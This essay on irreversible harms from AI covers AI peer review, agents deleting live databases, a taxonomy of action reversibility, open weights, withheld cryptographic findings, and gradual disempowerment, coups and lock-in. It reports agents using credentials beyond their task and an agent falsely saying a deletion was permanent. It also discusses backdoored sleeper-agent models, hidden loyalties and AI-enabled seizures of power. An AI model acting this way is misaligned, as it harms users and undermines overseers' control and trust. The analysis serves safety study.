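AI can make up for some lost oversight, and in some fields it already finds problems that people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers had raised, 81.8% were correct.

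A panel of only AI reviewers would be less useful than one would expect from its size. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Reviewers that make the same criticisms may also miss the same faults. If three reviewers each miss 30% of faults independently, the panel misses only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), but if they all miss the same faults, it misses 30%, the same as one reviewer. Three AI reviewers also made only 46.3% of a human panel's specific criticisms, so *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* recommends adding AI to human panels rather than replacing the human reviewers.

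AI does worse at judging which research on AI safety is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* (August 2026) by asking models to pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score 50% on average, and with only 92 pairs, luck alone can move a score by 10 points, so the best model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

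In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. The test is too small to show that models' judgment has become worse, but there is no sign that general progress in AI has improved it. The experts' labels are also opinions, and the human score suggests that experts often disagree with each other.

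These results suggest that AI is best at checking other AI when the evidence is specific, such as a cheat described in a model's reasoning or an unsupported claim in a paper. It can't yet replace the people who decide what to look for. Someone also has to check the AI's criticisms, and the 81.8% figure could be calculated only because scientists could still tell which ones were valid.

### What rebuilding would take

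Some of these losses are much easier to reverse than others. The table sorts them roughly from easiest to hardest.

| What people have lost | What it takes to rebuild | Why delay makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| The habit of checking | Accurate error rates and random audits | Missed errors pile up |
| A skill they once had | Regular practice without AI | Skilled people retire |
| Time to review everything | More reviewers or less output, and a review of the backlog | The backlog grows |
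| A skill they never learned | Full training | Teachers who have the skill retire |
| Reasoning that reveals cheating | An unaffected model, or new training without the penalty | Later models may learn from the affected one |

The ordering is a judgment based on what each repair requires, because nobody has measured the recovery times. A loss can also move down the list. A hospital whose experienced doctors are out of practice can recover in months, but if it waits until they retire, it has to train new doctors from the beginning.

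At the software company's April 2026 pace, the changes that no person had reviewed would add up in a year to almost as much as its entire annual output before AI. Hiring enough people to review new work would not reduce that backlog.

Attempts to restore readable reasoning are the hardest to judge because a failed attempt can look like a success. A developer that kept a copy of the model from before the penalty can go back to it. A developer that retrains the affected model may see it mention shortcuts again, but can't easily count the ones it still leaves out. To count them, the developer would need tests where it already knows the model cheated, such as tasks that can't be solved honestly.

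The obvious way to protect human skills is to keep practising without AI, but people may make more mistakes while they do. If the less experienced Norwegian doctors did a fifth of their colonoscopies unaided, they would miss polyps in about 1.5 more patients per 100 than if they always used AI. Occasional practice also may not be enough, since the doctors in the Polish study were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided when their detection rate fell. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI entirely before researchers measured their performance again. If both results are right, a month without AI might preserve more skill than a few unaided patients each day, but nobody has compared the two.

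## Which actions involving AI cannot be undone?

People who catch an AI system's error immediately may still be unable to undo it. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, asked for help within ten minutes, but he didn't get the data back until Sunday.

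### How PocketOS lost and recovered its data

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, so it searched for an access token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent guessed that the volume belonged only to the test environment, but the volume held the live data.

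The hosting company, Railway, kept PocketOS's backups on the same volume, so the backups seemed to be gone too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fires or hardware failures. The deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

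Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), which doesn't mention AI, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If Railway keeps disaster backups for every customer, as Abdelwahab writes, that customer's data may also have been recoverable. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, which may have helped him reach someone who would look harder for his data.

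Railway then changed the command so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours, as deletions made through its dashboard already did. If an agent makes the same mistake now, its owner can cancel the deletion during that time. Whether people can undo an action often depends on the design of the system around it.

An AI agent's statements about whether an action can be undone are unreliable. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's live database and told him he could not roll back the deletion. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered his data, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*.

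In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of a Swedish competition show weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). The backup system had failed, so the producers had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI.

### Five classes of action

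In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose sorting an agent's actions by how far people can reverse them. The table lists their five classes and the share of tools in each, based on a registry they compiled.

| Class | What it means | Example | Suggested rule for the agent | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a file | Act freely | 62.1% |
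| R1, restorable | The actor can put everything back exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Adding a table to a database | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to an account | Ask every time | 7.3% |
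| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it | Sending a private file to an outsider | Never act alone | 21.5% |

Exact restoration has three requirements:

- Someone saved the complete earlier state.
- The actor can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

PocketOS's data met only one of these conditions. A saved copy existed, but Crane could not restore it himself, and the rental firms' customers had already arrived to find no booking. Railway later restored the records, but the disruption to that weekend's rentals could not be undone.

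The requirement about outsiders is the hardest to meet through better engineering. A company can keep more backups and authorize staff to use them, but restoring them doesn't make anyone forget a leaked file. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

### How an undo can erase a colleague's work

Suppose an agent puts an error into the first paragraph of a shared contract at 10:00, and a colleague corrects the fifth paragraph at 10:30. If someone restores the 9:59 copy at 11:00, the agent's error disappears and so does the colleague's correction. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit on four small text files. All four gave the same results:

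| After the agent's edit | Restore the old copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Undoes the error | Undoes the error | Undoes the error |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Undoes the error and keeps the colleague's work |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

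Where the table says the file was left alone, a human has to sort out the two edits.

Similar problems appeared in other software. When the researchers removed a database table that an agent had added, to undo its action, they also erased a row that someone had later added to the table. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the original would have found nothing wrong. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, undoing the latest change removed a colleague's newer contribution from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

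Waghmare and Sufi chose these scripted tests to probe particular weaknesses, so the results can't show how often such losses happen. They do show that a mistake becomes harder to undo the longer it goes uncorrected, because people add more work on top of it. An edit that its author could have reversed in a second may later take several people to fix.

### How many tools can do something irreversible?

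The registry covers 536 tools that agents can use, such as commands for editing files, querying databases or sending messages. Most only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 115 (57%) are classed as irreversible.

The registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it, and gives it a starting label based on the most serious thing it can do. The share of agents' changes that are irreversible may therefore differ from 57%. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with AI assistance and describe them as provisional.

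Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools (50.7%), and were higher for 67 and lower for six. The sample included all 31 tools listed as restorable in the registry, but Sufi put only two tools in that class. Many of the differences depended on whether an outsider might observe the change and who could reverse it.

Waghmare and Sufi warn against reading the 50.7% as a measure of accuracy or as proof that the classes don't work. Sufi, a co-author, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools, and nobody independent has rated the tools yet. Still, the low match suggests that clear definitions aren't enough to determine a tool's label, because the label depends on the circumstances.

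Whether closing a browser tab can be undone depends on the browser and the page. In the tests, reopening a closed tab brought back unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text from a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. Labelling "close tab" as always reversible or always irreversible would therefore be wrong for some users. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible, which is cautious but requires people to approve more actions.

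### What repair cannot reach

Suppose an AI agent's mistake does 100 units of harm, 20 of which cannot be undone. If people undo 90% of the other 80, they remove 72 units and 28 remain.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put this kind of reasoning into a formula. The two researchers work at the US Federal Reserve, though the views are their own. They adapt a rule that banks use to estimate losses on loans:

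expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Severity is the harm left after people have repaired what they can, which is 28 units in the example. If the mistake has a 5% chance of happening and reach stays the same, the expected harm is 1.4 units. Perfect restoration would lower it to 1.0, while halving the chance of the mistake would lower it to 0.7.

The probability of a harmful action depends on how many steps an agent takes before anyone checks it. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one harmful action is 11.4% over 12 steps and 21.4% over 24. Doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the probability under Nagaraj and Lee's own formula, although they describe the growth as faster than proportional.

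An action's reach is how much it can affect, including through permissions nobody expected the agent to use. Crane's token had far more reach than its purpose required.

Multiplying the average of each factor can badly underestimate the harm because the factors tend to rise together. An attacker who tricks an agent into a harmful action may also hide the evidence and gain wider access. In a simulation with invented numbers, Nagaraj and Lee found an expected loss of $1,775 per session, compared with $838 from multiplying the averages.

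They then prove that, under certain assumptions, neither review nor repair can replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. In their example, a company will accept an average loss of at most $2,500 across the worst 1% of sessions. An irreversible catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in up to 0.59% of sessions. Catastrophes can therefore make up 59% of the worst 1%, and the average loss there is at least

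0.59 × $50,000 ≈ $30,000

That is about twelve times the limit. The company can meet its limit only by making catastrophic actions impossible for the agent, and in the cheapest acceptable plan it does this for about 99% of them. Better backups don't help because nobody can restore what a catastrophe destroys, and more review doesn't help because, under the proof's assumptions, review can't stop a catastrophic action.

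### What if approval comes first?

This proof depends heavily on the assumption about review. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this, and describe the assumption as a claim about how a particular system is built, which the system's owners have to defend. If reviewers can block some catastrophic actions, the minimum loss shrinks in proportion, and review can partly replace prevention.

Without prevention, reviewers would have to stop more than 98% of catastrophic actions to bring the average loss in the worst 1% of simulated sessions below $2,500. That average was about $148,000 because catastrophes in the example usually cost more than $50,000.

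In an earlier simulation in the same monograph, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, including catastrophic ones, but they can't examine everything. Even with as much review as the simulation allows, about 0.066% of sessions end in an irreversible catastrophe, or about 660 in every million. This result is a better argument for prevention than the proof, because it holds even when review works fairly well.

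The timing of human review matters a lot, because a reviewer can refuse a payment that needs their approval but can't recall one they find in yesterday's log. Nagaraj and Lee's examples of prevention include sending irreversible actions through a separate process with its own authorisation. By that definition, compulsory approval outside the agent's control is already a form of prevention, so the proof counts less against human review than it first appears to.

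Approval still fails when the person approving doesn't look carefully, and agents can ask for it very often. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where different rules would have required approval. Under one rule, once the agent had read data, any action that could send data out counted as irreversible unless the destination was on an approved list. This rule would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to a specific action. A simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or changes something, would have done so in 18.

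The stricter rule triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs, nine more than the simpler rule. At about 1.6 requests per run under either rule, a company with 10,000 runs a day would get roughly 16,000 requests a day, and people who get that many may start approving them without reading. The replay also can't show whether anyone would have refused the 29 harmful actions. All 11 additional catches depend on treating web pages the agent reads as a possible source of exposure.

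Companies can reserve approvals for the few irreversible actions an agent needs and remove its ability to take the rest. PocketOS's agent didn't need to delete storage volumes. Railway offered tokens that covered a single project, according to Abdelwahab, but its process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane adds that no token could be limited to one kind of operation. A token that worked only for web addresses would have prevented the deletion without requiring anyone's approval.

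### Releasing a model's weights

Developers also take irreversible steps. The clearest example is publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters), because developers can't recall the copies. Even weights released to a limited group can become public. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, but within about a week someone had leaked them online, and Meta never got the copies back.

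A developer that finds a flaw after releasing a model's weights can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it, and people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. OpenAI could restrict access to the model behind most of the Hugging Face incident because it had never released the weights.

There is a strong case for releasing a model's weights. Researchers can study an open-weight model from the inside, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Small firms and poorer countries can adapt a model that they could not afford to build. Anyone with a copy can also keep using the model after its developer retires it, whereas outside researchers can't repeat their experiments on a retired model that ran only on the developer's servers.

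Supporters of release also argue that a model should be judged by the risk it adds, which is small if an equally capable model is already public. This argument is reasonable for most releases, but not for the first model with a new dangerous ability. It can also mislead if each developer considers only the risk added since the last release, because many small increases can add up to a large one.

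The risk depends partly on whether a model's safeguards still work after someone modifies it. Many safeguards come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and further training can reverse this. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that a small amount of additional training could remove much of a model's tendency to refuse. Even ordinary, harmless training data sometimes weakened it.

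Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to work better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on fairly small models. Their filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for much longer than models with safeguards added after training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out.

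Safeguards on released weights also have to last much longer. If someone defeats the safeguards on a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer can repair them, but it can't repair copies of a released model that other people hold, so the safeguards on those copies have to withstand every method that anyone later invents. If the chance of someone finding a working method were 10% a year, the safeguards would have a 65% chance of failing within ten years.

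Developers can reduce the risk by releasing in stages. OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months in 2019, from smallest to largest, and watched for misuse between releases. It could not take back a version it had published, but it could have stopped before releasing the largest. A developer can also offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights once it knows more about how people use it.

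### The withheld cryptographic findings

Publishing a discovery can be as irreversible as publishing a model. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies named no algorithms and will not publish their methods.

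The companies can keep the methods secret now and publish them later, but they cannot withdraw them once published. Other researchers learned from the announcement alone that there were weaknesses to find. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs", so someone else may discover the same weaknesses.

Secrecy therefore mainly gives organisations time for the real fix, switching to newer "post-quantum" standards. These use different mathematics, which the companies say doesn't share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. If rivals need a year to rediscover the methods, an organisation that switches in six months is safe from new attacks, but one that takes two years is exposed for the second year.

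Switching may not protect data that attackers have already copied. If the weaknesses affect message encryption as well as digital signatures, someone who recorded encrypted messages years ago could eventually read them. The companies haven't said whether this is possible.

Withholding the details also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the findings or work out which of their systems to fix first, and bitcoin owners can't tell whether the flaws affect the signatures that protect their money. On December 2, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but the same day it said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two assessments, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the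 Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that month that this was the best time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was still choosing its new standards. At best, he thought, attempts to break the proposed standards would give people real confidence in the ones that survive.

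Green's argument works well for a scheme like HAWK, because its designers can repair or abandon it before anyone depends on it. The argument is weaker for cryptography already in use across the internet, because attackers could use a published method before most organisations had switched to a replacement. Once they have switched, publication would be much less risky, and outside researchers could check what the companies found.

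## Could control over society become entrenched beyond recovery?

Nobody can take back a published model, but voters, courts and governments can still respond to the damage it does. Some researchers worry about a larger loss, in which people can no longer influence what governments and companies do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls such a loss permanent when people have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to get it back. Spain under Francisco Franco met only the first condition. Spaniards could not vote him out for 36 years, but they held free elections within two years of his death in 1975.

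Researchers have described several ways AI could make both conditions true. Institutions might gradually stop needing people, a small group might seize power with AI's help, or a government might use AI to make its rule last indefinitely.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs workers who pay taxes, soldiers who obey orders and citizens who mostly follow the law without coercion. Companies need staff and customers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, institutions would have less reason to look after people, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

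Some steps in this argument have much better support than others:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Good historical evidence, though historians disagree about how much this mattered |
| AI becomes able to do nearly all work better or more cheaply than people | Conjecture, although AI already does some of it |
| Institutions that no longer need people serve them less | Indirect and mixed evidence from oil states |
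| Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another | Examples of single links, but the full loop is conjecture |
| People cannot reverse the loss | Conjecture |

The oil states are examples of "rentier states", whose governments get most of their income from natural resources and need little tax from citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the government spends heavily on citizens' jobs and services. They support the argument in a different way, because their citizens live fairly comfortably but cannot vote out their rulers.

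Statistical studies disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) replied that oil did hinder democracy once governments had taken control of the revenue in the 1970s. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one, so strong institutions may survive when a government stops depending on its citizens' taxes. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a government hardly needs its people.

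The link between economic and political power is easier to document. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes. In culture, harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die with them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could keep spreading such an idea. The evidence that chatbots already narrow people's beliefs is preliminary.

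Fixing one part of the problem could make another part worse. If AI takes most people's jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could still buy food, but they would depend on the government, which would depend on the AI companies. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends passing such a tax early, before governments lose their incentive to care for citizens. Voters would then still have leverage when lawmakers write the tax, but passing it early could also speed up the shift to a government that depends on AI revenue.

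### How voting, buying and striking could fail

Kulveit and colleagues argue that each of the usual ways to correct an institution would become weaker:

| Correction | Why it works now | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Governments need voters' taxes and cooperation between elections | Elections continue, but officials rely on AI that voters can't follow, and lose little by ignoring them |
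| Buying | Most people have wages to spend | Wages fall, and companies earn more by supplying AI-run businesses |
| Striking | Employers can't easily replace everyone | AI does the strikers' work |
| Revolt | Soldiers and police may refuse orders | AI predicts unrest and operates weapons |

The argument is most convincing for strikes. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work. A general strike that stops half of that work costs it 40% of its revenue. If only 10% comes from people's work, the same strike costs 5%.

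Buying power might last longer, because people who own shares or land would still have money. Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical reason not to rely on this. England's landowners were rich when the industrial revolution began, but they lost power to entrepreneurs whose wealth grew faster.

The argument is weakest for voting. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most rich democracies compete for their votes and hesitate to cut their pensions. Law and habit can protect a group that the economy doesn't need. But pensioners live among workers whom the government does need, and who expect to retire one day, so we can't infer from the pensioners' case whether a whole population could keep its influence without working.

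People might also lose control while living comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay prosperous but decide less and less, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The relative kind could come with rapid growth, less crime and better public services, so many people might see no reason to object. Whether it would be a catastrophe depends partly on values. Someone who cares mainly about living standards could reasonably accept it if the prosperity lasted, but people would have no way to demand that prosperity back if it ended.

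### More chances to correct, or fewer alarms?

A slow loss of control seems to give people more time to respond than a sudden one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls sudden catastrophes *decisive* and slow ones *accumulative*. An accumulative catastrophe ends when a modest shock causes a collapse, but gradual disempowerment can happen without such a shock.

Extra time helps only if people can still use it. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 10% chance each year of noticing a slow loss of influence and reversing it.

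| Yearly chance of correction | Chance of correction within 20 years |
|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 88% |
| Starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year | 40% |

If the chance keeps falling, waiting longer hardly helps. Even unlimited time after year 20 would add less than half a percentage point, and more than half of the 40% comes from the first three years. People would be less likely to stop this slow danger than a sudden one they had a 50% chance of stopping.

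Slow losses also produce fewer alarms. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had a date, a victim and a company that admitted responsibility. A parliament that follows AI advice a little more each year offers no comparable moment to object. Kasirzadeh compares this to a frog in slowly heated water. Slow harms offer more chances for correction, but the best chances come early, when the evidence is weakest. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, made worse because the people who would correct the harm are losing influence.

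### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. In Jedlička's view, both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who expect AI to take their jobs or their freedom can organise before it happens, so predicting these losses may help prevent them. In an early sign of this, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought the idea to a general audience in October 2026, with one researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem".

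Workers have often resisted machines. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. American screenwriters struck for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI.

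Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be worldwide. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. Different institutions will probably produce different results, and people in one country can learn from failures in another.

This is a strong objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. The criticism that Kulveit and colleagues ignore resistance is less fair, because they discuss how the state, the economy and culture might keep one another in check. They argue that using one to restrain another can shift the problem elsewhere, as when a government supports everyone with AI revenue, but they also believe people can still intervene. The screenwriters' strike fits both views, because it succeeded while the studios still needed writers. The two sides disagree about whether people will organise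 while they still have such leverage.

Jedlička's own account includes a reason to worry about entrenchment. People whose jobs and investments depend on AI could form a powerful bloc that defends its expansion, and their number would grow as AI spread.

### How fast can AI replace people?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute an earlier step. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. After researchers invent a better AI method, companies still have to turn it into products, people have to change how they work, and institutions have to change their rules.

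Each stage of developing and adopting a technology takes time. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around it, nearly 40 years after the first central power station. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn by crashing. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to work that AI can't yet do, and they expect a growing share of that work to be controlling AI.

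If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will keep their economic leverage for a long time and can correct problems as they appear. For example, regulators introduced new trading curbs after the "flash crash" of 2010, to which automated trading was thought to have contributed. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from many kinds of failure, over drastic controls designed for superintelligence. Restricting advanced AI to a few companies could even make it easier to seize power.

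Their later work has kept to this position. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns readers not to adopt the view just because GPT-5 disappointed them. By the same reasoning, one impressive model doesn't refute it. In his slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan advises policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion" and concludes that on catastrophic risks "we have work to do but we're on track".

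The evidence on how quickly AI is adopted is already dated, and adoption can be fast where there are few safety rules. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, developers doubled their output in about a year, and human reviewers couldn't keep up. This is only one company in the industry best suited to AI, so it doesn't show that hospitals or courts will change as quickly.

A deeper reply is that gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on speed. Electricity changed factories, but people still had to run them. If AI eventually does both the work and the supervision, a slow transition may only delay the loss of human control. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but that the more important question is how AI will affect human life as a whole.

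The main question is therefore whether people will always have valuable work to do, and measuring adoption today can't settle it. I think the normal-technology view gives good reasons to expect time for correction, but weaker reasons to expect that people will still be necessary after that time runs out.

### Coups that need fewer people

A small group could also take power long before AI replaced most workers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) analyses this danger. Until now, anyone trying to seize a country has needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, lawmakers got into the building and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. South Korea's Constitutional Court later credited the citizens who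 resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

AI could make such refusals less important in three ways, according to Davidson and colleagues:

- Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally.
- Someone secretly trains AI systems to serve a particular person, and other institutions then adopt them.
- A few people get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

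A simplified calculation shows why replacing people matters. Suppose a coup needs 100 people to cooperate, each has a 5% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. The chance that all 100 cooperate is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

If reliable AI systems replace 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real coups can succeed despite some refusals, and people often wait to see what others do, so only the direction of the change can be relied on.

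There is good evidence that coups have failed because people refused to take part, and some evidence that developers could hide a loyalty in a model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. But a hidden trigger is much simpler than a lasting plan to put someone in power. It is still conjecture that AI could replace most of the people a coup needs, and governments would first have to hand over weapons and administration to AI.

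Copying a model could also protect a country. If one model runs many parts of a government and its developers have trained it to refuse illegal orders, every copy may refuse, which would make refusals more reliable than they are among frightened soldiers. But a plotter who controlled the training could give the model a hidden loyalty, and every copy would share it.

Davidson and colleagues recommend setting rules against using AI for a coup, auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, and giving more than one institution access to the most capable systems. These precautions have to be in place before a coup, because the people who carry out a successful one control the auditors as well as the army.

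### Could AI make a regime permanent?

Most dictatorships eventually fall or change, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove many of the reasons why. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. William MacAskill develops the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

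Suppose a world government wants to keep its constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, then gives it control over police and military robots. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the AGI in use learns and changes, the government reloads the original to check that later versions still follow the same goals. MacAskill compares reloading the original to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

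| What has ended or changed past regimes | How AI might prevent it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders die | A digital copy or an enforcing AGI doesn't age | Exact copying of software works; a faithful copy of a leader's mind is conjecture |
| New generations want something else | Rulers design AI successors and perhaps influence children's values | Conjecture, though companies already shape models' behaviour |
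| Soldiers and officials defect | AI enforces the rules | Conjecture |
| New technologies or disasters upset plans | Advanced AI predicts and manages them | Conjecture |
| Foreign rivals intervene | One power dominates, or defence becomes much easier than attack | Partial historical examples, none permanent |

The claim that an AGI can be copied exactly is the strongest part of the argument, but an exact copy could still make unexpected decisions in a world its designers never imagined. The plan also requires far more reliable control than developers have now. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke rules in tests. A failure of control might weaken the regime or entrench goals that nobody chose.

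Rulers would not need all these tools at the beginning. MacAskill suggests that a government secure for 10 years could use them to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, reaching what the essay calls "lock-in escape velocity". A calculation with invented risks shows how much depends on the government becoming safer over time:

| Risk of losing power | Chance of lasting 10,230 years |
|---|---|
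| 10% in every decade | Practically zero |
| 10% in each period, with every period twice as long as the last | 35% |
| As above, but the risk also halves from each period to the next | 81% |

The span of 10,230 years covers ten periods, the first lasting 10 years and each later one twice as long as the one before. In the bottom row, the chance of never losing power is also about 81%, because the later risks become tiny. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has shown that a real government could reduce its risks this way.

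Supporters of the idea recognise some of these weaknesses. Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in, but he called his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. MacAskill isn't confident that lock-in will happen, but thinks it likely enough to deserve attention.

### Fallen regimes and rival states

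The strongest evidence against permanent lock-in is that many rulers have expected it and been wrong. Hitler's "thousand-year" Reich lasted 12 years. The Soviet Union had a vast army, secret police and control of the press, but it broke up in 1991 after 69 years. Its defenders' last attempt to save it failed that August, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Rulers make mistakes, their supporters quarrel, and plans for the distant future rarely work out.

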